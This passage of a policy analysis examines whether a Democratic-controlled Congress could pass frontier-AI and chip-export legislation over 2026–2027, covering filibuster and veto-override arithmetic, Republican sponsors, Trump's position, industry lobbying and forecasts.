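| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None | — |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 | 16–17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

The Senate can pass most bills with a simple majority, but the minority can use a filibuster to stop them from reaching a vote. Ending debate normally takes 60 senators, regardless of how many are present. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences can slightly lower the number of votes needed. If three Republican senators were absent, 65 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need nine Republicans instead of 11.

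For every Democrat who defects, one more Republican is needed to end debate or override a veto. Defections matter less when only a simple majority is needed, Stevenson points out in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats*, because Democratic leaders could lose five of their 56 senators and still win.

Some progressives want to abolish the 60-vote rule, but many Democratic senators are wary, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Court Senate Republicans for Deals* (2026), which quotes Politico. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (2026) also reports divisions in the party. Abolishing the rule would do little for an AI bill while Trump is president, because a bill with 56 votes would still be 11 short of overriding a veto. It would also let a future Republican majority pass a moratorium on state AI laws with 51 votes.

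Democrats could also try budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills without a filibuster. Such a bill might fund the government's AI testers but probably couldn't create a licensing system, because each provision has to be mainly about the budget. The president could still veto the bill.

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that winning 11 Republicans may not be much harder than winning four. Few senators are near the ideological center, so a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. With 12, it would have 68 votes, and the Senate could override a veto. By the same reasoning, Democrats might have to give up much of what they want before any Republicans supported the bill.

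### Republicans who have backed AI or chip bills

Support from Republicans is much broader for chip controls than for rules on frontier models. These members have sponsored or backed measures on each:

- **Chips, Senate:** Jim Banks, Tom Cotton, Dave McCormick and Tim Scott.
- **Chips, House:** Brian Mast, John Moolenaar, Bill Huizenga and Mike Lawler.
- **AI models, Senate:** Hawley has a safety bill with Richard Blumenthal, and John Kennedy announced a "kill switch" bill in September.
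- **AI models, House:** Celeste Maloy, Pat Harrigan, Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin.

If every Democrat supported a chip bill, the four senators on the chip list would provide enough votes to end debate. A frontier bill would still be two votes short if every Democrat and the two senators with their own AI safety bills supported it. Those two could also reject a Democratic text, since a senator can want a kill switch and still oppose a new licensing agency.

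An override of Trump's veto is much less likely. Only five House Republicans have sponsored measures on AI models, about a sixth of the Republican votes needed, and some of them may want a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. All five serve in the outgoing House, and some may not return in January.

Their numbers could grow as the 2028 election approaches. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argued in Transformer, the publication Hashim edits, that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The main obstacle was getting Republican leaders to schedule one. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc,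 2026) found no timetable for votes on the Hawley, Kennedy or Sanders bills. Democrats will control that timetable from January.

### What Trump has said and done since the election

The White House has sounded more open to working with Democrats since Trump's "VETO" message on election night. Its spokeswoman Lauren Bis told Stevenson that Trump was willing to work with them, but that they would be working against the American people if they pursued "sham investigations and radical left policies." Neither statement was specifically about AI.

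The president's actions on AI since the election have been mixed. His administration has tightened chip export rules, but he helped Jensen Huang return to Nvidia, and his task force has relied on voluntary agreements for frontier models.

One reason to think Trump might sign a frontier bill is that the government already reviews new models, a process Hashim and colleagues liken to the MONITOR Act's licensing system. They don't predict that he would sign that bill, but their comparison suggests that signing it would be a smaller policy change than his speeches imply.

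Trump might like some of the powers in the bills, too. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary he appoints. A president who wants influence over AI companies might accept the authority to block their models, particularly if courts began to question the informal system. Some Democrats could hesitate to give him that influence.

A bill that overrides state laws would also give the president something he has sought since 2025 and failed to get by executive order. He could present it as his national standard, even if Democrats had written most of its safety rules.

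There is more reason to doubt that Trump would sign the bills as they stood in December, because they lack the override of state law. MONITOR would also impose mandatory licensing, which Trump's June order explicitly avoided. In mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, after Trump met AI executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

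MONITOR's similarity to current practice can also give Trump a reason not to sign it. If he can already get companies to submit their models for review, the law would give him little new power. It would also add published procedures, judicial review and scrutiny by a Democratic Congress, whereas an informal system lets him decide when to be strict.

Relations between the two sides are likely to get worse in the new year, when the committees that would negotiate an AI bill with the White House will also be investigating its dealings with Nvidia. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider "none or close to no" Trump nominees over the next two years. If the FRONTIER Act became law, it could be left without a confirmed official to run it, because its main regulator is an under secretary of commerce, a rank that normally requires Senate confirmation.

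If Trump neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law as long as Congress is still in session. He could let a popular bill take effect that way and still criticize it.

The chip provisions are more likely to become law because they are in the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him only on the defense bill for 2021. He had objected to that bill partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto, and the Senate voted 81 to 13. Many Republicans who would support Trump on a separate technology bill are unwilling to block funding for military pay and weapons on his behalf.

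### The industry's approach to Democrats

On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that AI industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress even as the White House welcomed them. After the election, Haven described the industry as "frantically pivoting" toward Democrats. Haven, who wants strict rules, expects companies to use their money to persuade Democrats to accept self-regulation.

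The companies mostly offer support for some federal rules. Anthropic, for example, showed members of Congress a draft bill before the election. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called around the start of December for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. Nvidia now says it supports chip legislation it once fought.

The companies' requests are clearest in Anthropic's draft. In return for the draft's safety rules, the company wanted federal law to override state laws and the government to need court approval before blocking a model, though it has promised to revise the text. A useful test of any company's support for regulation is whether it would accept the same federal rules if states could still pass stricter ones. If it wouldn't, the deal could leave people in Illinois with weaker protection than they have now.

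Lobbyists' disclosure reports for October to December are due on 20 January, so the public doesn't yet know how much each company has spent since the election or whom it has hired. The reports will list the issues lobbyists worked on and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but not every meeting with a member of Congress.

The companies' money still gives them influence, even after their poor results in November. Transformer's Veronica Irwin expects AI spending on the 2028 campaigns to far exceed the industry's spending on the midterms. House Democrats who narrowly won conservative districts will be up for reelection that year, and opposing the industry could hurt their chances. But accepting its help could anger primary voters, especially after AI executives gave so much to Trump's side.

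### How strict Democrats want to be

Democrats generally want stricter rules than Republicans, but both parties are divided (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). From most to least strict, Democrats' proposals include Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban on superintelligence, Adam Schiff's licensing system, and Trahan's safety plans and audits.

The House majority is large enough for leaders to ignore small groups of dissenters, but not large ones. If every Republican voted no, 43 Democrats would have to join them to defeat a bill. Progressives could reach that number if leaders offered companies an override of state laws, and moderates might reach it over a ban. Casey Burgat of George Washington University told Stevenson that influence in the Senate will shift "from individual holdouts to groups of them".

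Several new Democratic senators represent states that usually vote Republican. They may accept limits on data centers or chip sales to China but be wary of a large new federal agency. Democratic senators who hope to run for president in 2028 have the opposite incentive, because they need to appeal to primary voters.

Democrats also have to decide whether they want a law or a campaign issue. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects them to pass some popular bills knowing that Trump will veto them, to show voters what they would do after 2028. A strict AI bill would suit that purpose, since it would not need to attract Republicans in the House. Trahan argued in Transformer that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters want. Enacting them sooner probably means accepting a weaker bill, and perhaps returning to the question of state laws.

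### Forecasts for early 2027

Predictions that Congress will "pass" an AI bill early in 2027 can mean either that one chamber will approve it or that it will become law. A House vote is fairly likely during the year, given the majority's size and the bills already written. Politico reports that Democratic leaders want to move measures with Republican appeal in their first 100 days, which end in mid-April. AI bills could be among them, but ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) reports that House leaders have put health care and ending the Iran war first.

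Committee approval doesn't guarantee a vote either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Republican leaders were responsible for that delay, so it is weak evidence of how Democrats will handle floor votes. But the frontier bills will also have to restart the legislative process in January.

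A frontier AI law is unlikely by mid-April. It would need votes from at least two more Republican senators than have proposed AI safety bills, agreement between the chambers, and the approval of a president who has so far preferred voluntary deals. Burgat sees little room for "bipartisan legislating right now". Klaassen, Klonick and Smith are more hopeful that the midterms could lead to a federal standard, though they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

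Congress can move quickly when the president agrees. The 2024 TikTok law went from introduction in the House to President Biden's signature in 50 days, helped by support from both parties and its inclusion in an urgent foreign aid package. Among the AI measures, only the chip provisions now have similar advantages, and they could become law before the new Congress meets.

Frontier AI rules would have a better chance in the next defense bill, which Congress will probably finish in December 2027, than in a separate bill in the spring. Sponsors would have most of a year to find Republican votes, and Trump could block the rules only by vetoing the whole defense bill. An opportunity could come sooner, on 12 February, when his task force's 120 days run out. If the White House responded by proposing its own law, the debate would shift from whether Trump would sign anything to how much of state law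 Democrats would give up for his signature.
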